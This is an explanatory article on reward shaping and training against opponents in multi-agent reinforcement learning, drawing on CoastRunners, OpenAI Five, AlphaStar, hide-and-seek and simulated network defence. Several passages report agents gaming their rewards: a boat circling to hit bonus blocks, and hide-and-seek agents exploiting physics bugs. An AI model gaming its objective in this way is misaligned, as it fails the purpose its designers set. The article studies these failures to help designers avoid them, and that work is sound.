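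Krakovna and colleagues, who described the flipped Lego block, also describe a historical case from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly, but the agent also earned reward for hitting green blocks along the course, so it circled, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. OpenAI, which ran the experiment in 2016, reported that the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

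In a game with an opponent, a bonus for one action can also change how often agents choose the others. Suppose two players learn rock-paper-scissors by self-play, and each receives an extra 0.3 points for playing rock. At the new equilibrium they still play rock a third of the time, but they play paper 43% of the time and scissors only 23%, because paper beats the rock that the bonus encourages. Under the real rules, an opponent who always plays scissors beats this mix 43% of the time and loses 33%, for an average gain of 0.1 points a game, whereas the equilibrium without the bonus can't be exploited.

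### Bonuses that cancel

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one kind of bonus leaves the optimal policy of a single agent unchanged. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher in states that seem more promising. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains when the potential rises, but has to pay when it falls.

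In the loop example, let Φ be 1 inside the zone and 0 outside. Entering the zone earns 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. Leaving one step later earns 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.99. The two rewards cancel, so the agent has no reason to circle.

The same cancellation happens on any path. Over a game of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

F(s₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, s₂) + … + γᵀ⁻¹F(s_{T−1}, s_T) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

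because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential of every final state is 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That number depends on where the game started and on nothing the agent did, so it lowers the return of every policy equally and their ranking stays the same.

The discount factor and the zero potential at the end are both easy to get wrong in the definition. If a designer leaves out the discount factor and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the agent gains 1 for entering the zone and loses 1 for leaving, but the loss comes later and is discounted to 0.99. Each lap then earns 0.01, and endless circling earns about 0.5. That is harmless when a win is worth 10, but with a potential of 100, circling would earn about 50 and the agent would circle again. If the opponent's base has a potential of 20 and the designer doesn't set it to zero when the game ends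 there, an agent can rush to the base, lose, and keep a bonus of almost 20, about twice the value of a win.

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) extended the result to games with any number of players, including games that aren't zero-sum. Each player i can have its own potential Φᵢ. Shaping lowers the value of everything player i could do in state s by the same amount, Φᵢ(s), so a change of policy that didn't increase the player's value before shaping still doesn't. The original and shaped games therefore have the same equilibria.

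Lu and colleagues also prove that only this form of bonus has the guarantee. A bonus of any other form may change the equilibrium in some game. It could still be harmless in the designer's game, but the designer would have to show that separately.

Under the theorem, a designer can shape only one side's rewards, since the other players' potentials can all be 0. The rewards then no longer sum to zero at every step, but the equilibria are still those of the original game. Shaping one side is useful when the designer knows what progress looks like for a defender but has no good measure of it for the attacker.

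### What the theorem leaves open

Potential-based shaping doesn't always speed up learning. A potential that is highest in the corner furthest from the goal still satisfies the theorem, but an agent trained with it will probably spend much of its early training in that corner. Lu and colleagues cite a result by Wiewiora that helps explain this. In Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, shaping can have the same effect as starting from particular estimates. The potential is in effect a first guess at how good each state is, which saves time unless the guess is bad and the agent has to unlearn it.

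The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Suppose two defending agents each choose between investigating an intrusion and staying at their posts. If both investigate, each gets a reward of 5. An agent that investigates alone gets 0, and one that stays gets 4 whatever the other does. Both investigating is an equilibrium, and so is both staying. Investigating has the higher expected reward only if the other agent is more than 80% likely to investigate too, so staying is the safer choice. Garrido-Merchán notes that independent learners whose choices are noisy tend to settle on the safer equilibrium even if another gives everyone a higher reward. Shaping preserves both equilibria, so the agents may still end up in the worse one. They may also reach neither, because no learning rule in which each player ignores the others' rewards converges to a Nash equilibrium in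 every game.

This matters less in two-player zero-sum games, where all equilibria have the same value. But even there, the guarantee applies only to equilibria, not to the policy the agent has when training ends.

Hidden information makes it harder to find a useful potential. A natural potential for a network defender is minus the number of machines the intruder controls. The defender can't observe this number, but the simulator can use it to compute the bonuses, which still cancel. However, the agent then loses reward when the intruder takes over a machine undetected and gains reward when the intruder happens to leave, and both changes look like noise to the agent.

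Finally, bonuses that satisfy the theorem preserve the original objective, including any mistakes in it. If the reward for winning already encourages the wrong behavior, these bonuses will help the agent learn that behavior sooner.

### The reward for Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019 after ten months of training with a dense reward. Berner and colleagues wrote most of that reward at the start of the project, using their knowledge of the game. It gave each hero 5 for a win, subtracted 1 when a hero died, and added reward for gold, experience, health and destroying enemy buildings. They say they modelled it loosely on potential-based shaping, but that the guarantees don't apply.

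Two of its terms show the difference. The health term depends only on a hero's current health, so losing half and regaining it gives a net reward of roughly zero, as it would with a potential. The gold term adds 0.006 for every unit gained and subtracts nothing when the hero spends or loses gold. The reward therefore keeps growing as the hero collects gold, and 1,000 units add 6 before any adjustment, more than a win does.

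Berner and colleagues adjusted these rewards in three ways. First, they subtracted the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward, so that the total over both teams was always zero. If every hero in the game collects the same amount of gold, none of them gains any reward. Two copies of an agent in self-play therefore can't both gain reward by peacefully gathering gold, although each still gains by gathering more than the other.

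They also reduced every reward except the one for winning as the game went on, multiplying it by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. Heroes become much stronger over the course of a game and earn more rewards of every kind, so without this adjustment, training would concentrate on the late stages. The adjustment also makes the other rewards smaller relative to the reward for winning. Destroying one of the enemy's barracks gives each hero a reward of 6 before the adjustment, but after 40 minutes this falls to 6 × 0.6⁴, or 0.78, compared with 5 for winning.

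The last adjustment, "team spirit", determines how far heroes share their rewards. If a hero earns ρ on its own and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄,

where τ is the team spirit, between 0 and 1. Suppose one hero earns 10 and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 2.

| Team spirit τ | Hero who earned 10 | Each of the other four | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
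| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 7.6 | 0.6 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

At τ = 0, each hero can easily tell what its own actions earned, but has no reason to help its teammates. Suppose a hero can die, losing 1, so that a teammate gains 3. The team's average rises by 0.4, and the hero who dies receives −(1 − τ) + 0.4τ, which is positive only if τ is above about 0.71. At τ = 1, the sacrifice increases the hero's reward, but an idle hero earns as much from a teammate's success as the teammate does. Berner and colleagues ultimately wanted τ = 1, but found that lower values made early learning less noisy.

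A smaller experiment rewarded the agent only for the result and lengthened its planning horizon from 180 seconds to an hour. To the researchers' surprise, the agent learned to beat their hand-written bot consistently. It reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for the bot and 254 for the version that beat the champions. It played the opening less well than it fought later on. The agent could therefore learn from a sparse reward even over 20,000 steps, but it needed far more games than an agent with the full reward. Nobody has run the same comparison at the scale of the full project, so we don't know whether the intermediate rewards limited the final agent.

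### Fading the bonuses out

Bansal and colleagues used bonuses for a different purpose, to get training started, and then removed them. Their simulated wrestlers earned 1,000 for knocking the opponent down or out of the ring, and lost 1,000 for a defeat or a draw. At first they also earned a dense "exploration reward" for skills such as standing. If sₜ is the exploration reward at step t and R is the reward for the result, the agent received

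rₜ = αₜsₜ + (1 − αₜ)R at the final step, and rₜ = αₜsₜ before it.

The weight α fell steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 500 rounds of training, or the first 1,000 for the penalty shoot-out. Halfway through this decline, standing was worth half its original reward and a win was worth 500. The bonuses were present for only about 10–15% of training, and after that the agents learned from results alone.

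To test whether removing the bonuses mattered, Bansal and colleagues also trained agents that kept them throughout, then played the two kinds against each other over sets of 800 games. The agents whose bonuses had faded won by a clear margin. The agents that kept their bonuses tended to specialise in one part of the dense reward. The wrestlers learned to stand and move towards the middle of the ring, and a goalkeeper learned to stay upright without learning to save the ball.

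A humanoid wrestler earned 5 for each step it stayed on its feet. With a discount factor of 0.995, standing forever was worth 5/0.005, or 1,000, the same as the reward for a win. Ignoring smaller reward terms, a wrestler could earn almost as much by surviving a long bout as by winning it, with less risk of a fall.

Fading works with any bonus, whereas potential-based shaping needs a particular form. However, fading requires the designer to choose a schedule for removing the bonuses. If they disappear before the agent has started to win occasionally, it is left with a reward that it never finds. The agent may also keep habits it learned from the bonuses after they are gone. I therefore expect fading to work best with bonuses for basic skills that every good strategy needs, such as standing up, and less well with bonuses that favour one strategy over another.

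### Sparse and dense rewards in network defence

In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) give the most thorough comparison in a contested setting. They trained agents to defend simulated computer networks, a task for which designers have mostly used elaborate dense rewards.

Their first simulator, Yawning Titan, is deliberately simple. An attacker enters a chain of 2 to 50 machines, or nodes, at a fixed point and tries to spread along it. It attacks in 90% of steps, and its attacks always succeed. The defender can scan the network, restore a node or, in the extended version, place a decoy. Each episode lasts 100 steps. Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents for every combination of reward, network size and order of moves, and tested each agent for 1,000 episodes.

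Comparing the agents required a score that didn't depend on any of the training rewards. The simulator's usual reward depends only on the network's state at the end of each step, so it is unaffected if the attacker takes a node and the defender restores it within the same step. Bates and colleagues instead counted compromised nodes both during and at the end of each step, and used the larger number. When the attacker moves first, even a perfect defender averages 0.9, because the attacker takes a node in 90% of steps before the defender can respond.

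The table gives the average over all network sizes and orders of moves, with decoys available. Lower is better.

| Reward per step | Type | Compromised nodes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if no node is compromised, −1 if all are | Sparse | 2.00 | 1.38–2.63 |
| +1 if no node is compromised | Sparse | 2.69 | 2.02–3.36 |
| −1 per compromised node, plus charges for actions | Dense | 6.21 | 5.10–7.32 |
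| −1 per compromised node | Dense | 6.29 | 5.14–7.44 |
| −1 if all nodes are compromised | Sparse | 10.29 | 9.10–11.47 |

On the 50-node network with the attacker moving first, all 25 agents trained with each of the top two rewards found the optimal policy. None of the agents trained with dense rewards did, and they averaged 10 to 12.5 compromised nodes. The task became much harder when the order of moves varied, because the attacker could then act twice in a row. Agents trained with the top two rewards then averaged 18 and 27 compromised nodes, and those trained with dense rewards averaged 31 and 32. The best agent trained with either of the top two rewards averaged only 0.94 compromised nodes, so in this setting it is worth training many agents and keeping the best.

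The reward at the bottom of the table is also sparse, but it penalises only total defeat. Once the defender improves enough to avoid total defeat, it has nothing more to learn from. When the attacker moved first, agents trained with this reward earned an average of 0.0, the highest possible, while the attacker held an average of 9.3 nodes.

The poor result for the plain dense reward is more puzzling, because that reward penalises almost exactly what the score counts. An agent that optimised it perfectly would do very well, and on the 10-node network 7 of the 25 agents trained with it did find the optimal policy when the attacker moved first. Most agents failed to learn the right behaviour even though the reward made it optimal or close to optimal. This differs from the CoastRunners boat, whose reward made the wrong behaviour optimal.

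Bates and colleagues checked whether the difference came from using bonuses instead of penalties. On the 10-node network, they subtracted 1 from the best simple reward, so the agent received 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise. The agent did about as well as before in most settings. They also turned the dense penalty into a bonus for each healthy node, but this didn't help much. The advantage seems to come from judging the network as either clean or not, without giving partial credit.

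They also report that training fluctuated 20 to 30 times less with the two best rewards than with the dense ones. I would put less weight on this because their measure uses each reward's own scale, and dense rewards are much larger numbers. The simple bonus for a clean network and the plain dense penalty tie at 0.12 on their normalised measure of how much separate training runs differ.

### When the sparse reward is too rare

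Where sparse rewards did well, the agent received them from the beginning because each episode started with a clean or nearly clean network. When the attacker moved first, a well-trained defender received the reward at all 100 steps. A humanoid that can't stand, by contrast, rarely reaches a goal that would earn it a reward.

An earlier paper by the same group shows what happens otherwise. In one experiment in Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *Less is more?*, the defender moved first and had no decoys. The network could then end a step clean only if the attacker happened to do nothing, which it did 10% of the time. The dense reward now did better on all the larger networks:

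| Nodes in the network | Sparse bonus for a clean network | Dense penalty per node |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 1.76 |
| 20 | 6.98 | 2.88 |
| 50 | 12.68 | 8.30 |

Once the defender could place decoys, it could prevent attacks and keep the network clean. The sparse reward then led to no compromised nodes on networks of up to 20 nodes. This is the best evidence in either paper on when to choose a sparse reward, because the reward was the same in both experiments and only the defender's ability to earn it had changed.

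An opponent can deliberately make the reward rare. Suppose an attacker keeps a foothold on one machine that the defender can't clean. An agent rewarded only for a clean network earns 0 whether the attacker holds 1 machine or 49, so it has no reason to contain the damage. With a penalty for each compromised machine, the agent would still score worse at 49 than at 1. Neither paper tested such an attacker.

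### Where the default reward did better

The second simulator, MiniCAGE, is more realistic. It has 13 machines in three connected parts: users' machines, an enterprise network, and an operational network containing the server that the attacker wants to disrupt. Bates and colleagues compared three sparse rewards with the simulator's default dense reward. The "worst 5%" column averages the 5% of episodes with the most compromised machines, which is the kind of tail-risk measure used earlier to define success.

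| Reward | Compromised machines, average | Worst 5% of episodes | Hits on the operational server per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse bonus | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 |
| Sparse bonus and penalty | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 |
| Default dense reward | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 |
| Sparse penalty | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 |

The sparse bonus has the best average, but it beats the default reward by only 0.12 machines, and their 95% intervals overlap slightly. The default reward does clearly better in the worst cases, and its agents let the attacker disrupt the operational server about a ninth as often. Adding a penalty for that disruption to the sparse bonus didn't help, since the attacker still disrupted the server an average of 2.56 times per episode.

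Agents trained with the two rewards defended different parts of the network. Against agents trained with the sparse bonus, the attacker spent most of its time on users' machines and rarely got further. Against those trained with the default reward, it gained full control of enterprise machines 21.8 times an episode, compared with 1.3 for the sparse bonus, but almost never managed the final step. The default reward's penalties help explain this. The agent loses 1 for restoring a machine and 0.1 a step for leaving a user's machine compromised, so restoring a user's machine is worthwhile only if it keeps the machine clean for more than ten steps or stops the attacker from spreading. The agent loses 10 for a hit on the operational server, which gives it a strong reason to protect that server.

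Bates and colleagues consider it untenable in a real network to let an attacker sit next to the most important server. They suggest that more exploration or tuning might fix the failures of agents trained on sparse rewards. Both points are reasonable, but if the operational server runs a power station, 0.03 hits an episode may matter more than anything else in the table. Their score gives that server and an office laptop equal weight. Although the score is independent of the training rewards, it still expresses an objective, which is closer to "keep every machine clean" than to "protect the server".

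Agents with the sparse bonus also restored machines less often than the default agents, 66 times an episode compared with 86, although nothing in their reward discouraged restoring. In Yawning Titan, however, when the attacker moved first, agents with the sparse bonus restored a node at every one of the 100 steps, compared with 81 to 88 steps for agents with dense rewards. If restoring a machine interrupts people's work, the designer can't count on a sparse reward to keep restores rare.

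All the attackers in these experiments followed fixed scripts and weren't trained to beat the agents, so the results can't show which reward produces a defence that is harder to exploit. The dense rewards were also not potential-based. Bates and colleagues leave open whether anyone can construct a workable potential for network defence, where the defender sees only part of the state. Their results give good reason to distrust the dense rewards in common use, but they don't show that carefully shaped ones would fail.

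### What the researchers recommend

Bates and colleagues recommend a sparse reward tied directly to the goal as the default for network defence, but advise against one that only penalises bad outcomes, because its signal disappears as the agent improves. They also recommend scoring agents on the true state of the simulator, varying the order of moves, and reporting the worst cases and differences between training runs. They don't claim that sparse rewards are always better, and note that other safety-critical tasks may not begin in or near the goal state.

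*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives similar advice, based on a workshop with 25 specialists from universities, industry and government. It advises designers to justify and document the reward, avoid unnecessary bonuses, and reward a few states that match the goal and that the agent can feasibly reach. The two papers share authors, and the workshop paper cites the group's own experiments for this point, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The workshop paper also recommends that attackers vary, change strategy and ideally learn alongside the defender, and that designers record which machines attackers reach and how often.

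Before training, a designer can check whether the agent can feasibly reach the reward by running a random policy. If the random policy earns the reward in a few per cent of episodes, a sparse reward is probably worth trying first. If it earns nothing in 10,000 episodes, the agent will need help, either from a potential or from bonuses that fade. As an alternative, Hicks and colleagues suggest starting with a small, simple network and enlarging it during training, so that the agent can learn the value of a clean network while it is still easy to keep one clean.

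## Choose the opponents the agent trains against

The same reward can produce very different behaviour depending on the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that trains against someone who always plays rock learns to always play paper, and then loses every game to anyone who plays scissors. An equilibrium player is no better to train against, because every policy averages zero against it, so the agent has nothing to learn from. The designer needs opponents that get harder to beat as the agent improves, usually by training them too.

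### The latest copy, past copies and populations

In the simplest form of self-play, the agent plays against its own current policy. Both sides are then equally skilled throughout training, which keeps the outcome uncertain, as a sparse reward for winning requires. Fictitious self-play keeps frozen copies of earlier versions of the agent and draws opponents from all of them with equal probability. Population training runs several agents at once, often with different starting policies or roles, and some populations also evolve the agents' internal rewards.

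Zhang and colleagues describe all these schemes with a single table, in which each row gives the probabilities that one policy trains against each of the others. Self-play against the latest copy assigns all of a row's probability to the newest policy, and fictitious self-play divides it equally among the older ones.

An agent can't play against a copy of itself if the two sides have different jobs. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which each side adapts in turn while the other's policy stays frozen.

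Rock-paper-scissors shows why it matters which copies of itself an agent trains against. Suppose the first version plays rock and each new version is the best response to the one before. The versions then cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever. Each version beats its predecessor in every game, so the training log looks excellent. But each version always plays the same move, so an opponent who knows that move wins a point every game, and exploitability stays at 1 throughout training.

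Each new version is now the best response to the average of all earlier versions, and it switches option if there is a tie. The second version still plays paper. The third faces a history of half rock and half paper, against which paper averages +0.5, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so it also plays paper. The fourth switches to scissors. The table shows how many versions have played each option.

| Versions so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
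|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 34 | 33 | 33 | 0.01 |

The average approaches the equilibrium of one third each. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) states that the same convergence holds in every two-player zero-sum game.

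The guarantee covers only the average. The hundredth version still plays a single option and is as exploitable as the first, so a designer who deploys the newest policy alone loses the benefit. To keep it, they would have to pick a saved version at random for each match or train one network to imitate the mix. Neural networks also never reach an exact best response, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the result of any particular training run, though it does show why training against old opponents helps.

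Playing old opponents also takes training time. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that fictitious self-play can waste many games on much weaker players. If an agent picks its opponents uniformly from 100 saved versions and always beats 80 of them, it learns almost nothing from about four games in five.

Two experiments from 2026 support different sides of this trade-off. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) trained agents for a card game on a limited budget. Agents that always trained against the current policy won 43.5% of games against the hardest of three scripted opponents, compared with 40.6% for agents that trained against saved versions. The current-policy agents also did better against that scripted opponent than agents that had trained only against it. The advantage over training with saved versions is small, and the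 paper suggests that the wider mix of opponents may produce more robust agents after longer training. Win rates against three scripts also don't measure exploitability.

In *ShuttleArena* (2026), simulated badminton players that mostly played recent versions of themselves tended to stop improving after about 3 million training steps. The researchers suspected that the players had adapted too closely to one style, so for the next 3 million steps they drew most opponents from a broader range of past versions. It seems reasonable to train against the latest copy at first, when almost any change is an improvement, and to add older copies as progress slows.

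### Hide-and-seek

A hide-and-seek experiment at OpenAI is the best-known demonstration of how much training against opponents can add to a simple reward. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with three to nine movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

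A game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers couldn't move and nobody earned anything for hiding or seeking. After that, the hiders received 1 at each step if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents received −10 for going too far outside the play area, a square 18 metres across. No part of the reward depended on touching a box or a ramp. The agents nevertheless went through six phases:

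| Phase | Games played by then | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Early in training | Hiders flee and seekers follow |
| Fort building | About 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them |
| Ramp use | About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the forts |
| Ramp defence | About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
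| Box surfing | About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort |
| Surf defence | About 458 million | Hiders lock the boxes before building |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the final phase.

The reward stayed the same throughout training, but each team's progress changed which actions earned the other team reward. Seekers had little use for ramps until hiders built forts, and hiders gained nothing by locking ramps until seekers began climbing them.

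This progress depended on the scale of training. In the standard setup, each update to the network used a batch of 64,000 short pieces of play, and the agents needed 132 million games and 34 hours to reach ramp defence. Halving the batch size made little difference to the number of games needed. OpenAI reported in its summary that agents trained with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 never reached ramp defence in the games allotted. A designer who tried only the small batches might have concluded that the reward was too simple to produce tool use.

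Some reductions in the arena's randomness also ended the sequence early. With random walls, all six phases appeared even when every game had one hider, one seeker and seven boxes of fixed shapes. Without walls, the agents reached only four phases when team sizes varied and only two in one-against-one games. In some of those one-against-one games, the hiders ran away using a box as a moving shield. The walls seem to have mattered more than variety in general, perhaps because they make the first forts easier to build.

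### Strategies the reward could not tell apart

Baker and colleagues welcomed the forts and ramps as human-like tool use, but also found agents exploiting small inaccuracies in the simulation. Some hiders left the arena while shielding themselves with boxes. According to Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's findings, hiders also exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

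Box surfing is the fifth of the six phases, and Baker and colleagues also list it among the exploits. An agent in the simulator could move itself even when it wasn't touching the ground, so a seeker could stand on a box, grip it, and move the box along with itself. Baker told Quanta Magazine that the discovery was exciting, but someone training a warehouse robot would probably call it a bug.

A seeker earns a reward of 1 for each step it sees a hider, whether it got there by climbing a ramp or by surfing on a box. The reward depends only on who can see whom, so changing its size would not separate the two behaviours. The designer has to record how the agents moved, check whether a real body could move that way, and then correct the physics or penalise the behaviour. Until then, the other team also trains against the exploit. The hiders' final skill, for example, was a defence against surfing,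 which is possible only in that simulator.

The penalty for leaving the arena corrected one such problem. Without it, according to Packt Hub, hiders in rare cases ran endlessly with a box. How often the penalty applies matters as much as its size. A hider gains 2 points a step by staying hidden instead of being seen, so five steps of successful hiding outside the arena would offset a single 10-point penalty, but no amount of hiding would offset a 10-point penalty applied at every step outside.

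Agents can also surprise the designer without exploiting any error. In another version of the game, seekers earned 3 for each food pellet they collected and hiders lost the same amount. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase, when the seekers couldn't move, to push them into a corner and trap them there with boxes. The rules allowed this, so a designer who wanted agents to learn to guard food would have to change the rules.

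### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and see only part of the map, many strategies beat one another in cycles. Vinyals and colleagues therefore trained DeepMind's program AlphaStar in a league of twelve agents and regularly added frozen copies of them to a shared pool of players. Three of the agents were main agents, one for each of the game's races.

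| Type of agent | Number | Opponents | Return to the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% current main agents, 50% past players of every type, 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, with some games against past ones while it rarely wins | After beating all main agents in over 70% of games, or after a time limit |
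| League exploiter | 6 | Past players of every type | 25% chance after beating every player in over 70% of games, or after a time limit |

The starting policy was trained to imitate human games. All three types of agent earned 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and main agents sometimes also earned rewards for following a strategy from a human game. Vinyals and colleagues say the types differ only in their opponents, when they save copies, and how likely they are to reset.

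Those differences give each type of agent its own objective. A main agent has to play well against every player in the league, so it learns to be robust. A main exploiter only has to beat the current main agents, and can do so with a trick that would lose to any other player. A league exploiter looks for a strategy that no player in the league can counter. When either exploiter finds a winning strategy, a frozen copy of it joins the pool and the main agents have to learn to beat it.

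AlphaStar chose past opponents by prioritised fictitious self-play. If x(B) is agent A's win rate against player B, then A meets B with probability

P(B) = f(x(B)) / Σ f(x(C)),

where the sum runs over all candidate players C. The default weighting is f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ, which favours opponents that A usually loses to, and more strongly so for larger values of p. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents of about equal strength. For four possible opponents, the rules give these shares of games:

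| A's win rate against the opponent | Equal shares | (1 − x), p = 1 | (1 − x)², p = 2 | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 25% | 7% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 25% | 60% | 76% | 21% |

Equal shares train the agent for a good average result, while the default weighting moves it towards the worst-case objective. The difference is largest for rare exploits. Suppose the pool holds 900 players, and a main agent beats 899 of them 95% of the time and the last one 10% of the time. With equal shares, it meets that last player in 0.1% of games and can ignore it with almost no effect on its average result. The share rises to 2% with p = 1 and to 26% with p = 2.

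AlphaStar's final main agents ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. In smaller experiments, Vinyals and colleagues found that plain self-play also produced highly rated agents, but those agents forgot more of what they had learned. The human matches were anonymous, so opponents couldn't study AlphaStar and plan against it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the matches don't directly measure how exploitable it is under repeated play. Self-play Go programs also had strong results against people, but their weaknesses went unnoticed until researchers trained opponents to find them.

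### What a league costs

Each of the twelve agents trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's specialised processors. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at Tencent tried to reproduce the league with far less computing power, for one race on one map. Their system generated games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate and learned from them at about 1/30 of its rate.

At that scale, AlphaStar's design didn't work. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the rest of the league used few kinds of units. The exploiters were a large part of the problem. AlphaStar's exploiters could reset to the starting policy and become competitive again within a day or two. Tencent's exploiters would have needed more than ten days after each reset to train for the same number of steps, and with fewer steps they could hardly catch up with the main agent, which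 never reset.

Han and colleagues reduced the work each exploiter had to do. They prepared six extra starting policies from human games that featured particular units or tactics, so that an exploiter could begin with a distinct strategy. An exploiter could also continue from an earlier one that won between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent, instead of starting over. In one-week comparisons, these changes produced a more varied league and a stronger main agent. They also gave the main agent some hand-written rules about the game, and later kept each new version close to the previous one, which sped up improvement considerably.

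After 57 days, the agent had won 35 of 36 games against human players ranked Master or Grandmaster. This is good evidence that a smaller league can produce a strong player, though in a narrower version of the game. Each opponent played few games, so the results provide little more evidence about exploitability than AlphaStar's matches did.

More recent projects often train a single agent and replace the live exploiters with a fixed collection of opponents. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a racing agent drew 75% of its opponents from about 55 saved copies of itself, favoring recent ones. The rest came from 20 fixed policies, including four that had learned only to drive fast laps and ignored other racers. Murgoci and colleagues trained a poker agent against hand-written weak players and a fixed-size league of its own versions. A new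 version replaced the lowest-rated member of the league if it had a higher rating. They stored older versions separately because the strongest players make few of the mistakes that the agent was supposed to exploit.

Training against a fixed collection of opponents takes much less compute than training against a league of live exploiters, but a fixed collection can't adapt to exploit new weaknesses the agent develops. If a single weakness would cause a serious failure, it is probably worth training at least one live exploiter.

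### Cycling and forgetting

A cycling agent seems to improve if each version is compared only with the one before. The designer should instead play saved versions against one another and record the win rates in a table. If the agent is making steady progress, later versions beat nearly all earlier ones. In a cycle, version 30 beats version 20 and version 20 beats version 10, but version 10 beats version 30. Ratings such as Elo can hide a cycle because they give each player a single number, so rock, paper and scissors would all get the same rating.

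Vinyals and colleagues also calculated the equilibrium mix over all the players saved so far. Old versions had little weight in it, which suggests that newer ones had overtaken them. If the league had been cycling, some old versions would have stayed in the mix. The remedy for cycling is to train against past versions, as in the rock-paper-scissors example.

Filling in these tables can take many matches. Han and colleagues needed about 4 million to compare half of their 583 saved players with one another, at 100 matches per pair. Testing only the current agent against all 583 would take 58,300.

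Even without a full cycle, an agent can forget how to counter an old strategy when it stops practising against it. An average win rate hides this, since an agent that beats 19 of its 20 past versions 95% of the time and always loses to the other still averages about 90%. Vinyals and colleagues logged the lowest win rate against any past version, which would be zero in this example. They also set aside up to 15% of their main agents' games for forgotten opponents and past exploiters.

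Prioritised sampling can also cause forgetting. Both of AlphaStar's weightings give no games to an opponent with a recorded win rate of 100%. If the agent later forgets how to beat that opponent, the recorded rate stays at 100% because the two no longer meet in training. AlphaStar ran extra evaluation matches to keep its win rates current. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) uses a method that takes less compute. It weights opponents by x(1 − x) but spreads 10% of the games evenly over the whole pool, so in the four-opponent example, the opponent the agent always beats would still get 2.5% of games.

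### When one side always wins

If one side wins almost every game, neither side learns much from a reward for winning. When a result is scored as 1 or 0, its variance is x(1 − x), where x is the win rate. This is 0.25 at a win rate of 50% and about 0.02 at 2%. AlphaStar therefore used x(1 − x) to choose opponents for struggling agents.

The designer should log each side's win rate and the share of training batches in which every game ended the same way. When one side keeps losing, the usual remedy is to match it against weaker past opponents until it starts to win, as AlphaStar did for main exploiters that won less than 20% of their games. Giving the losing side more training time or a head start can also help, and the hiders' preparation phase probably served as such a head start.

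A falling win rate for exploiters is harder to interpret. In AlphaStar's league, the main exploiters did worse as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents were growing more robust. Han and colleagues concluded from the same results that the exploiters could rarely keep up, so their computing power would have been better spent elsewhere. Since either explanation would produce a falling win rate, a designer can test them by freezing the main agent and giving one exploiter much more time to train against it. If the exploiter then wins, the main agent was less robust than the falling win rate suggested.

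### Collapse to one strategy

Both sides can also settle on a single way of playing, as Tencent's first league did. Win rates may stay near 50% while this happens, so the designer has to log behaviour, such as how often agents use each type of unit, opening move or route of attack. It helps to log the exploiters and the main agent separately, because varied exploiters show that the agent faces many attacks, and the main agent's behaviour shows whether it has learned different responses to them.

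Even AlphaStar may have had this problem. Han and colleagues examined its published games and found that its agent for the Zerg race built only four kinds of unit against Zerg opponents. They caution that these games may not be representative.

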